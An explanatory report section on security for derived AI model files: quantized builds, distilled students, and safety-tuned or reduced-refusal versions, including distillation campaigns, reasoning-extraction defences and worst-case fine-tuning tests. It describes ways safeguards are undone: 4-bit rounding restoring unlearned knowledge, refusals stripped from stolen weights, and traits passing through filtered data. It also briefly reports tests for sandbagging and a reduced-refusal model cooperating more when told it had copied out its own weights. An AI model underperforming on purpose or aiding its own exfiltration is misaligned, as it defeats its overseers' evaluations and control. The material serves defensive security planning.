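Anthropic gives no figure for its limit, so suppose that a developer picks one that makes the 16-bit file take 30 days to leave. That is about 67 gigabytes a day. The same limit gives much less time for smaller builds:

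| Build of a 1-trillion-parameter model | Size | Time at the same limit |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2 TB | 30 days |
| 8 bits | 1 TB | 15 days |
| 4 bits, with scales | 0.53 TB | about 8 days |
| 2.5 bits | 0.31 TB | about 5 days |

Real builds are a little larger because some weights stay at 16 bits. The 4-bit version of the large model in *K2-Horizon* is 214 GiB, which is 30% of the original's 706 GiB, so it would take about 9 days instead of 8.

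The developer's security staff would have about a week to notice the 4-bit file leaving, compared with a month for the original, although the 4-bit file has nearly all of the original's ability. To give them a month for the smaller file too, the developer would have to cut the daily transfer limit to about 18 gigabytes, which would also slow legitimate transfers. A developer should therefore base the limit on the smallest file that keeps the abilities it wants to protect, rather than reuse the original's limit for every build.

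### Changes that rounding can undo

Developers sometimes try to remove particular knowledge from a finished model, such as private details or copyrighted books, through further training called *unlearning*. A developer could also use unlearning to make a version without dangerous knowledge, and might then guard that version less closely, but quantizing it can bring the knowledge back.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested six unlearning methods on models that had learned either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. Four of the methods were also meant to preserve the model's other knowledge. Models treated with those four kept on average 21% of what they were supposed to forget. Rounding these models' weights to 4 bits raised this to 83%. At 8 bits, the models behaved much as they had at full precision.

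To see why, suppose unlearning changes the first weight in the earlier block of four from 0.42 to 0.39. At 4 bits, with a scale of 0.10, both values round to 4 and are converted back to 0.40, so the change disappears. At 8 bits, the scale would be about 0.0055, and the values would round to 76 and 71, so they would remain distinct. Unlearning methods that try to protect useful knowledge make small changes, and coarse rounding can erase enough of them to restore something close to the old model.

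Rounding restores only what the model had once learned. Zhang and colleagues also trained models without the material to be forgotten. For the news articles, 4-bit rounding raised such a model's score on questions about that material only from 33.1 to 36.0. It raised the score of a model that had learned the material and then undergone one of the unlearning methods from 27.1 to 50.9. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data therefore justifies a lower level of protection better than trying to remove the knowledge afterwards.

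The researchers also tried to fix this by making larger changes, but only to the parts of the model most closely linked to the unwanted material. For one method tested on the Harry Potter books, this cut a score for word-for-word recall at 4 bits from 75.6 to 16.4. However, the model's score on knowledge it was meant to keep fell from 51.3 to 35.5, and the results depended heavily on the training settings. *QUAIL* (January 2026) gave the same explanation of the failure and proposed an unlearning method designed to account for quantization.

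The experiments show that a derived file can be more sensitive than the file it was made from, but they used news and novels, so they do not show how much knowledge of viruses or hacking would return. A developer that has used unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge from a model needs to test the 4-bit build itself before lowering that build's protection level, because a good result at 16 bits may not hold at 4 bits.

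Safety tuning might be vulnerable for a similar reason if it also makes small changes to the weights, but there is less evidence for this. Jang and colleagues' experiments were about errors in tool use, though they cite Rath and Maliakkal (2026) as showing that compression can weaken safety-related behaviour. Weaker refusals would matter more for the public service than for protecting the file, since a thief may be able to remove the refusals anyway. Developers should still test refusals on the build that customers use.

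### Whether lower precision justifies weaker protection

An 8-bit or 4-bit build of a frontier model should have the same protection as its parent. Quantizing a large model this far usually lowers its score by a point or less on most tests, which is unlikely to bring it down to the public baseline. The published measurements come from open models with fewer than a trillion parameters, so a developer of a larger closed model should check its own builds, although the trend with size gives no reason to expect greater losses.

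A build quantized to 2 or 3 bits might qualify for a lower level of protection, but only if it performs no better than public models on long tasks in each dangerous area, even after further training. Few developers would gain much from this exception, because a build good enough to sell as the frontier model is probably also worth stealing.

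## Smaller models distilled from a frontier model

Unlike a quantized build, a distilled student usually contains none of its parent's weights. The protection it needs therefore depends on how much of the parent's ability it can learn from the parent's outputs. That varies with the type of output, and a developer training its own student can use types that customers never see.

### Three ways to train a student

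A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. The simplest form of distillation uses only the tokens the teacher picked. The student learns to predict them one at a time, as it would with human-written text.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used the teacher's probabilities instead. Suppose a text begins "She poured the tea into a", and only three words could follow:

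| Next word | Teacher's probability (p) | Student's probability (q) | Push from the word "cup" alone | Push from the teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.50 | +0.20 |
| mug | 0.28 | 0.20 | −0.20 | +0.08 |
| hat | 0.02 | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.28 |

If the teacher wrote "cup" and the student sees nothing else, the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) depends only on the probability the student gave that word:

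loss = −ln q(cup) = −ln 0.50 ≈ 0.69

If the student sees all three probabilities, the loss compares the two columns:

loss = Σ p(w) × ln(p(w) ÷ q(w)) ≈ 0.28

The sum is over the possible words w, and it is zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Training adds up this loss over every position in the text.

The last two columns of the table show how strongly one training step pushes the student's score for each word up or down. When the student trains on only the word "cup", the step lowers its score for "mug", although the teacher gave "mug" a probability of 28%. In other samples the teacher will write "mug", and the step will raise that score. Averaged over many samples, the pushes equal those in the last column. Someone who has only the teacher's text can therefore teach the student the same thing, but needs more text to do it.

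Both methods train the student on text it did not write. When the student runs on its own, it makes mistakes the teacher would not have made, and it has not been trained to recover from them. *On-policy distillation* addresses this by having the student write the text while the teacher scores each word. If the student writes "hat", the penalty is ln(0.30 ÷ 0.02), or about 2.7. If it writes "cup", the penalty is ln(0.50 ÷ 0.70), or about −0.3, which is a small reward.

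Distillation can take much less computing than reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training rewards the successful attempts. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter student that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, after training on its teachers' outputs. Alibaba then compared two ways of improving this student. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6% and took 17,920 hours of chip time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% and took 1,800 hours.

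### What only the developer has

An outsider normally cannot use the cheaper method, because it needs the teacher's probability for each word the student writes. *Adversarial Distillation*, a February 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), makes much the same distinction. Distillation inside a company can use the teacher's probabilities and its hidden states, the intermediate numbers inside the network, but outsiders often have only the outputs.

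Current frontier models write out long reasoning before they answer, and companies usually show customers at most a summary of it. The developer has the full reasoning. It can also query a version of the teacher that refuses nothing, with no monitoring program interfering and no limit on the number of queries.

An outsider can still have the teacher model grade the student model's answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accounts that Anthropic traced to DeepSeek used Claude as a grader for reinforcement learning. A grade for a whole answer gives the student model much less information than a probability for every word in it.

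Developers often save the teacher's outputs to train several students, or to repeat a failed run, without generating them again. Google's *Gemini 2.5* report (2025) says that its smaller models learn from a shortened list of the teacher's probabilities at each position, to save storage. The saved outputs contain no weights, so they are not a derived model, and a security policy written only for weights would not cover them. A thief could still use them to train a student on better data than any customer can buy.

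The file of saved answers can also be small. If a developer saves 800,000 answers with their full reasoning, averaging 5,000 tokens each at about 4 bytes a token, the text comes to 16 gigabytes, compared with 2 terabytes for the trillion-parameter parent. Under the limit on outgoing data in the earlier example, sending out the parent's weights would take 30 days, but sending out this file would take under six hours. If the answers came from a reduced-refusal version, the file may also contain dangerous instructions that anyone can read.

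### How much ability crosses

DeepSeek gave the best-known early demonstration of this kind of distillation in January 2025. Its report *DeepSeek-R1* describes six smaller models distilled from its 671-billion-parameter reasoning model. Each started as an existing open model from Alibaba or Meta and was trained on about 800,000 examples, three-quarters of them reasoning problems answered with the larger model's help. DeepSeek trained them only on text and did not apply reinforcement learning to them.

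| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| 70-billion-parameter student | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| 32-billion-parameter student | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| 7-billion-parameter student | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| 1.5-billion-parameter student | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |

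The 32-billion-parameter student has about a twentieth as many weights as the teacher and reached 87% to 91% of its scores. The smallest student did much worse. GPQA Diamond offers four choices per question, so guessing would score 25%.

DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter model from the same Alibaba family with long reinforcement learning instead of the teacher's answers. It scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model. The teacher's answers clearly taught the distilled model something that a model of that size could not easily learn through its own attempts. But the distilled models had already learned a great deal of mathematics and programming in their earlier training, and the teacher's examples trained them to use it in long chains of reasoning.

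*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that predicts a student model's error from its size, the amount of text it trains on, and the teacher's error. The researchers fitted it by training students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. The teacher's size matters only because it affects how well the teacher predicts text. A better teacher usually helps, but past a certain point a stronger teacher makes a small student worse because the student cannot imitate it.

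Their other main result is that, with enough text and computing power, a student of a given size does just as well by training on ordinary text without a teacher. Distillation reaches that performance sooner, but it is the better choice only when text and computing power are below a threshold that grows with the student's size. A thief with little computing power therefore gains more from a teacher's stored outputs than would a state that could train at full scale. This evidence comes from small models that had access to the teacher's probabilities, and it measures how well they predict text, so it does not show how many reasoning examples a modern student needs.

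*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report by 许, describes 2026 tests that Anthropic published in October. A student model trained on the complete reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%. The 8.6-point gap is the benefit of training on the hidden text instead of the summaries. The full gain from distillation would be larger if the summaries also helped. The student trained on summaries still solved most of the problems, so a model trained on ordinary customer-visible answers is not necessarily weak.

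### Narrow skills and general ability

A student model can match its teacher on one kind of task while remaining far behind on others. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed this with an earlier generation of models in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained open models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the students' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but more careful tests found that the students had mainly copied its confident style and had closed little of the gap on tasks that were rare in their training data. A student trained on many examples of one kind of factual question did get better at that kind.

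The DeepSeek students fit the same pattern with a much more valuable skill. Their training examples were mostly about mathematics, programming and science, and their published scores rose in those subjects. A developer that tests a programming student only on general knowledge could easily conclude, wrongly, that it learned little from the parent. A developer could also overestimate a student that writes fluently and in the parent's manner, since it may have learned little else.

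General ability is harder to transfer because no small set of examples covers it. A rival would need examples from every subject in which the teacher is better, and a small student would lack the capacity to learn them all. This difficulty offers limited protection, because a thief who wants a model for breaking into computers needs to transfer only that skill.

There is less direct evidence on dangerous abilities than on mathematics. OpenAI tested hacking ability in November 2026 for its report *Combatting adversarial distillation*. 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news story about the report, describes two groups of student models that began from the same base model. One group trained on exact reasoning and the other on the summaries and final answers that customers see. The first group generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning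 trace leaks to block model distillation*, adds that this advantage remained after a little reinforcement learning. The training material consisted of programming and defensive security work, but it also taught skills that OpenAI considers useful to attackers.

### Distillation as a way to limit a model

Some developers hope to use this selectivity for safety. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) lists distillation as one way to keep harmful knowledge out of a model. For example, a student trained only on a frontier model's medical answers might become excellent at diagnosis without learning how to help someone build a biological weapon. This could be a firmer limit than ordinary safety tuning, which leaves the knowledge in place. But a developer would need a separate student for each use. The report also calls the method exploratory because it is unclear how well it stops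 a user from rebuilding the missing abilities.

*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that training an open model on a safeguarded frontier model's outputs closed about 40% of the gap in dangerous chemistry between that open model and an unrestricted frontier model. Removing dangerous questions and answers from a student model's training set therefore doesn't prove that the student learned nothing dangerous. Its dangerous capabilities also depend on what it learns about related subjects and what it knew before training.

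Anthropic and OpenAI describe distillation by others very differently from their own. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, defines adversarial distillation as the systematic, unauthorised use of a model's outputs or reasoning to train or improve another model. Anthropic says that rivals can use distillation to acquire powerful abilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them, and that the copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum likewise says that student models can retain strong coding abilities while learning little of the teacher's safety training.

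These views are compatible because what a student model learns from its teacher depends on who chooses the questions. A developer making a medical assistant asks the teacher about medicine, while a competitor asks about whatever the teacher does best. A record of the questions used to train a student is therefore useful evidence of how sensitive that student is.

### What rivals tried to take

The campaigns that American companies reported in 2026 give some idea of how much outsiders value a model's outputs. In February, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude.

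| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it sought |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming as an agent, use of software tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use as an agent, programming, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, replacement answers to politically sensitive questions |

Most of the traffic targeted the skills in which Anthropic considers Claude strongest. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Customers do not usually switch that quickly unless the newer model's answers are more useful to them, so this is decent evidence that MiniMax expected Claude's abilities to transfer to its own model, though it does not show how much they did.

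OpenAI also reported a distillation campaign against its models in July. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, writes that the company saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users over two days, and that the number of users had grown to 15,000 when it shut the operation down on 28 July. The campaign targeted hidden reasoning, which had improved student models in both companies' tests. OpenAI attributed a core part of the activity to people working for Moonshot but published no technical evidence for this claim.

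US security agencies made broader accusations against six Chinese companies in September. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the claims had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a widely used, neutral technique. The second point is hard to dispute, and Anthropic itself says that frontier developers routinely distil their own models. The dispute is over permission to distil another company's model, which companies set in their terms of use.

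### The case that outsiders gain little

Nathan Lambert, who helped to build the open Olmo 3 models, doubts that these campaigns explain much of the Chinese companies' progress. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, his Interconnects reply to Anthropic's February post, he points out that customers cannot do distillation in the original sense, because the company's servers do not return the necessary probabilities. Customers can still train on "synthetic data", which is ordinary training text generated by a model, but using it well is a research problem. Text from a stronger teacher sometimes makes a student worse for unexpected reasons.

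Lambert also argues that the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, which requires the student to generate enormous amounts of its own text. Generating that text takes most of the computation, and nobody can buy it from another company's model. Stolen answers can help a developer reach that stage sooner, but they cannot replace the reinforcement learning.

Lambert's estimate of the amount of data gives more support to Anthropic's concern. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, the campaigns by Moonshot and MiniMax would have produced 150 to 400 billion tokens. That could meaningfully improve a model, since Olmo 3 used about 20 billion in the comparable stage of its training. But Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next model.

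The lack of access to the teacher's probabilities is a weaker objection than it seems, because an outsider can partly make up for it with more text. The probabilities make each word more informative, as the tea example shows, but DeepSeek's 2025 student models learned from text alone and still came close to their teacher in mathematics. The need for reinforcement learning is a stronger objection when the question is who can build a frontier model, but the teacher's text is still useful. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that some defences that look effective right after distillation weaken once the student is trained with reinforcement learning. Developers should therefore test their own student models after reinforcement learning as well as before.

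Much of the remaining disagreement is between answers to different questions. Lambert considers whether 150,000 exchanges would noticeably improve a frontier model as a whole. The threshold of roughly 10,000 transcripts in Anthropic's August risk report applies to one ability at a time, such as hacking. A collection too small to matter commercially could exceed that threshold, and the threshold is more relevant to deciding how to guard a file of stored answers.

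### Defences and what they leave to steal

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated in October that new measures had cut the data harvested by distillers by about 90% to 99%. *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, clarifies that this figure refers to extracted reasoning, not ordinary answers. Anthropic calls the evidence early, and no company can count extraction it fails to detect.

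One of the measures is preserved thinking, which stops programs that use Anthropic's newest models from changing the messages around saved reasoning in the middle of a conversation (Anthropic, *Preserved thinking*). It applies to every account for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only to new accounts for several slightly older models. 许 reports that Anthropic also runs programs that block attempts to extract reasoning, with fewer than one false alarm per thousand requests. 许 also reports that turning distillers away has cost Anthropic meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens.

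OpenAI reports a similar improvement. O'Shei writes that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier messages succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei objects that customers pay for this reasoning and need it, because it often gives the earliest sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions. Hiding it lets a faulty agent run longer before anyone notices.

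If these defences against customers collecting a model's reasoning work as well as the companies say, the full reasoning exists in bulk almost nowhere except on the developers' own storage, which makes the saved transcripts more valuable to a thief. Developers should therefore not keep millions of complete transcripts in a folder that any researcher can copy. They should protect the transcripts according to how much a student model could learn from them, which they can measure by training one on the transcripts.

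### Traits that filters do not find

Checking a student's training text can miss traits the student picks up from its teacher, because the text may show no sign of them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything else and trained a student on 10,000 of the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

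The researchers repeated the test with a teacher whose earlier fine-tuning had made it give harmful advice. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The student trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to about 10% of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for the original model.

The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. The main exception was a pair of OpenAI models that, according to the researchers, shared the same starting weights.

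Cloud and colleagues prove that shared starting weights are enough to produce the effect under certain assumptions. A simplified version of the argument is short. Suppose both models start from the same weights, and fine-tuning then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. The student takes one small training step of size η towards the teacher's outputs, on any text at all. If J describes how the outputs on that text respond to small changes in the weights, the student's step is

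step = η × Jᵀ J Δ

and its overlap with the teacher's change is

Δ · step = η × |JΔ|²

A square cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student in the direction opposite to the teacher's change, and usually moves it some distance in the same direction. The subject of the text affects only how far the student moves in that direction. The argument does not hold for a student with different starting weights, because its J is different.

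When a developer distils within one model family and the student starts from the same weights as its teacher, the developer has to test the student itself, because it may pick up unwanted traits even from clean training text. The experiments with language models concerned preferences and harmful conduct, so they do not show that knowledge of viruses could transfer in the same way. A skill did transfer in a much simpler test, in which a small network trained on a teacher's responses to random noise learned to recognise more than half of a set of handwritten digits. An outsider whose base model comes from another company should gain little this way.

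### Distillation after unlearning

Starting weights also explain why distillation can make unlearning last. Unlearning often hides knowledge without erasing it, as the experiments on quantized builds showed. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) proposed training a new model on the treated model's outputs. A student that starts from random weights has never contained the unwanted knowledge. If its teacher no longer shows that knowledge, the student learns the useful behaviour and has nothing hidden to recover.

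Training a new student from scratch takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also tried mixing random noise into a copy of the unlearned model's weights, then distilling the intact unlearned model into the noisy copy. More noise made the removal harder to reverse but required more training to restore the model's other abilities. In tests on language and arithmetic, the strongest version resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch without the unwanted material, using 60% to 80% of the compute. The method also improved resistance on a set of questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

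This is the best support for the Forum's idea of distillation as a limit, and it could justify guarding a student less closely than its parent. However, the models were small, and 60% of the cost of training a frontier model from scratch is still very expensive. The starting weights are also critical, because a developer that builds the student from a trimmed copy of the original parent, which is cheaper, puts back some of the weights in which the knowledge may survive.

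### Students that developers publish

Some companies release a student to everyone while keeping its teacher private. Google's *Gemma 2* report (2024) says that two of its open models learned from a larger model's probabilities. A 2-billion-parameter student trained this way averaged 67.7 on three tests, compared with 60.3 for the same model trained on the same amount of text without a teacher. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says that all the next generation's models were distilled, with 256 of the teacher's probabilities sampled at each position. Google does not name the teacher, but it was presumably a model that Google had not published, since the largest student, with 27 billion parameters, was the biggest Gemma at the time.

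Meta did the same more openly when it released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. It named Maverick's teacher as Llama 4 Behemoth and published some of Behemoth's test scores. Behemoth had nearly 2 trillion parameters, was still in training, and was not available for the public to download.

A release like this does reveal something about the parent. Gemma 3 uses the same list of tokens as Gemini 2.0, which makes it easier to match probabilities and shows outsiders how Google's closed models divide up text. The student's probabilities roughly imitate the teacher's, and anyone can inspect them without limit. If the student does well in a subject, that suggests the teacher is good at it too, although later training may have added some of the student's ability.

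Publishing a student does not reveal its teacher's weights. The student is not a fragment of the teacher, so nobody can use it to complete the teacher by replacing missing layers, as Huang and colleagues did. Google also does not release the teacher's answers, which would be more useful for training another student than the published student is, because that model has lost some of their detail. Publishing a student is therefore no reason to relax the protection of the teacher or its stored outputs.

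Before releasing Gemma 3, Google tested it with multiple-choice questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards and judged its knowledge to be low. That is a reasonable first check for a model of this size. If a model were distilled from a much more capable one, the developer would also need to test it after further training.

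## Safety-tuned, reduced-refusal and customer fine-tuned versions

A distilled student has to learn its parent's abilities from text. A fine-tuned version has them from the start, because fine-tuning only adjusts the parent's own weights. What matters for security is whether the adjustment made the file more harmful to lose, less harmful, or neither. Three scores on a test of some dangerous skill, such as breaking into computers, help to answer that:

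r = the version's score as it is

u = its score once someone has removed its refusals

w = the best score anyone could reach by training it further in that skill

A member of the public who uses the model through the developer's service gets roughly r. A thief with the weights can work towards w. The gap between them has two parts:

w − r = (u − r) + (w − u)

The first part is ability that refusals masked, and the second is ability that new training adds. Safety tuning lowers r but leaves u and w almost unchanged. Reduced-refusal tuning raises r to about u. A customer's fine-tuning usually has little effect on any of the three, unless the data teach the dangerous skill.

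### Refusals and stolen weights

Anyone with a model's weights can cheaply remove the refusals that safety tuning added. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by experts from many countries, adds that many users of published weights will lack the skill or the incentive to do so. A thief who has broken into an AI company probably has both the skill and the incentive.

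A developer should therefore use w to decide how to store a safety-tuned file, and use r only to decide whether to sell access to it. If the public version scores badly on a test of weapons knowledge because it refuses to answer, the low score reflects its refusals and is no reason to guard it less.

A model's conduct is generally much easier to change than its ability. In its February risk report, Anthropic notes that small amounts of fine-tuning can significantly affect a model's alignment, meaning roughly whether it behaves as its developer intends. The company therefore expects to reassess every newly fine-tuned model before wide use, except for small patches that use less than 5% of the original fine-tuning compute and that it has good reason to think are harmless. A thief could likewise change a stolen model's conduct significantly with a small amount of fine-tuning.

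### OpenAI's test of the worst case

Publishing a model's weights gives everyone the access a thief would get by stealing them. Before publishing, a developer therefore has to ask what someone could do with the weights, as it would when deciding how well to guard them. OpenAI faced this question in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b. Developers of other open models had mostly reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that such tests cover only the version the developer releases. They instead tested copies of gpt-oss that they had trained to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

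The assumed attacker has technical skill, good infrastructure and at least a million dollars' worth of chip time, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. This fairly describes many people who might want to steal a frontier model, though a state could spend far more.

The researchers compared their copies with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 below the "High" threshold in its safety policy. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For the biology tests, the researchers used a helpful-only version of o3 to approximate what an attacker might get by tricking the ordinary version.

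| Test | Result for the specially trained gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's own tests, against o3 | One point better on one test, worse on the others |
| Biology, tests by the non-profit SecureBio, against o3 | About the same on average |
| Biology, against open models | Generally the best, but often by little; 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 on SecureBio's tests |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Slightly better than before the training, within the margin of error, and below o3 |
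| Break-ins to simulated networks | 0% without hints, like every other model tested |

One of the biology tests asks for long written answers about the stages of making a biological threat. Human experts score about 20%. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it always refused, but the specially trained copy beat the experts. Testing only the released version would not have revealed this ability.

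On the hacking tests, by contrast, the released model had never refused, so there was no hidden ability to uncover, and further training added little. Most of its failures came from weak agent skills rather than a lack of hacking ability: it wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools, and gave up on promising approaches. Newer models are much better agents, so the same training might help an attacker more today.

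Wallace and colleagues also estimated how far repeated attempts could make up for limited skill. They calculated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. That many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention. But a well-funded attacker could afford them when working in private, for instance when searching published code for flaws, and nobody can limit how often a thief runs a stolen model.

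According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area, even after this training. OpenAI published the model but kept the specially trained copies private. This kind of test produces a copy more dangerous than the model being tested, because the developer has already done the training an attacker would otherwise have to do. The developer should protect that copy at its strictest security level and delete it when testing ends.

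### Applying the test to a closed model

A developer that wants to know how much harm the theft of a file would do can borrow this method, with some care over the comparison. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same special training, because they lacked the capacity to do it for every model. That flatters gpt-oss: part of its lead might vanish if DeepSeek R1 received the same treatment. The comparison that matters for theft is

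added danger = w of the file − w of the best public model

and a developer that trains only its own model will overestimate this difference. Other weaknesses push the estimate down. The researchers' training data were fairly small and patchy, with no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws, and their tools were basic. An attacker with better data could reach a higher w than they did.

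They also warn against judging a model only by how much more dangerous it is than those already public. If each new open model is a little more dangerous than the last, and each developer compares its own only with the last one, the public baseline can climb high without any single release looking reckless. The same problem arises when a developer relaxes its protection every time the baseline rises. An ability that could help someone cause a pandemic may deserve guarding even when a public model is nearly as good.

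One result of this kind can cover several files. When OpenAI later fine-tuned gpt-oss to sort content according to a written policy, it applied the earlier worst-case findings to the new models instead of repeating the study, because it had trained them without any additional biology or hacking data. This reasoning is sound because someone holding the parent could have done the same fine-tuning, so the parent's w already allows for it. It also covers a version tuned on an insurer's claims letters, but not one that a vaccine maker tuned on its laboratory notebooks or a security company tuned on its collection of working attacks. The developer would have to test those versions again.

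These sorting models are also a real example of a misuse classifier made from a large language model. OpenAI does not intend them for ordinary chat, but it tested how they behave there because people can use them that way.

### Few developers have followed

Other developers of open models seem not to have taken up the practice. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), from August, identifies only gpt-oss as a frontier open-weight model whose developer reported such tests before release. In November, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) called the tests necessary, on the grounds that ordinary tests give only a lower bound on the worst case. Its list of what an attacker might do to a model includes fine-tuning, quantization, distillation and merging the model with others.

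Part of the difficulty is that testers don't know when to stop. If a tester stops making progress after a month, the result shows only what a month's work could achieve, and a better method might appear the next year. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that assessing the worst case requires fine-tuning tests, but says it is unclear how to estimate that worst case rigorously. Any measured w is therefore a lower bound, and a developer should leave a margin above it.

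Some developers try to lower w itself by leaving dangerous material out of training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot left hacking data out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. The company says it cut the model's hacking skills, but an attacker might be able to train some of them back in.

OpenAI had discouraging results with this method. It roughly halved several biology-related training datasets for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from both gpt-oss and o4-mini, whose training data had not been reduced in this way, and compared the two. They found that gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would predict. Halving the data is a mild measure, though, and removing nearly all of it might still work.

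### Versions that refuse less

When Anthropic tests a production model, it also makes a reduced-refusal version of it. The ordinary model would decline many questions about biological weapons, so the company puts them to this version to estimate the worst that could happen if someone stole the model or found a highly effective way past its safeguards. It also uses such versions to produce training data for its misuse classifiers and to play dangerous users when testing other models. In the terms used above, testing a reduced-refusal version measures u, while measuring w requires further training in the dangerous subject.

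The February risk report assesses two of these versions, one of which is Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals. In Anthropic's automated tests, this version almost never refused, apart from rare cases involving suicide methods or the handling of model weights. It seldom refused even when its standing instructions told it to. It also cooperated significantly more than the ordinary version when those instructions stated that it had already copied its own weights out of the company.

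The other is Claude Gov, a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for classified government work. Anthropic had reduced its refusals for that setting, but the model sometimes went along with misuse beyond what the company had intended. A version that a developer describes as more permissive about one subject may therefore be more permissive about others, so whoever controls access to it should not rely on that description.

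Anthropic designed these assessments to look for sabotage and deception by the models, and found little cause for concern. It paid particular attention to *sandbagging*, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, and saw no clear sign of it. This also matters for security, because sandbagging would make every estimate of u too low. The assessments do not cover what a thief could do with the files. The best evidence on that is Anthropic's description of both models as lightly fine-tuned versions of production models, with capabilities likely to be very similar to those of the originals.

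If so, how much worse it is for an outsider to get the reduced-refusal version depends on what exactly the outsider gets:

| What the outsider has | With the ordinary version | With the reduced-refusal version | Extra gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Everything the model can do, after a little more training | Everything the model can do, at once | Small |
| An account or key | Whatever refusals, classifiers and monitoring let through | Far more, and nearly everything if the classifiers are off too | Large |

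A capable thief saves only a little time and work by stealing the reduced-refusal file instead of the safety-tuned one. The file would make more difference if it were posted publicly, because it would reach many people who could not have removed the refusals themselves. This is a reason to make few copies and delete them promptly, but it hardly affects the security level, since both files need at least as much protection as the parent model.

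The reduced-refusal version is more vulnerable through query access than through theft of its weights. Someone who can send it questions has much of what a thief would have while the access lasts, and doesn't need servers to run it. Encrypted storage and limits on outgoing data don't prevent this.

### The contractors who reached Mythos Preview

An incident Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 shows how people can misuse such access. Data-labelling companies employ people to write and rate answers for training. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at such companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. They used the key to access models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to trusted defenders.

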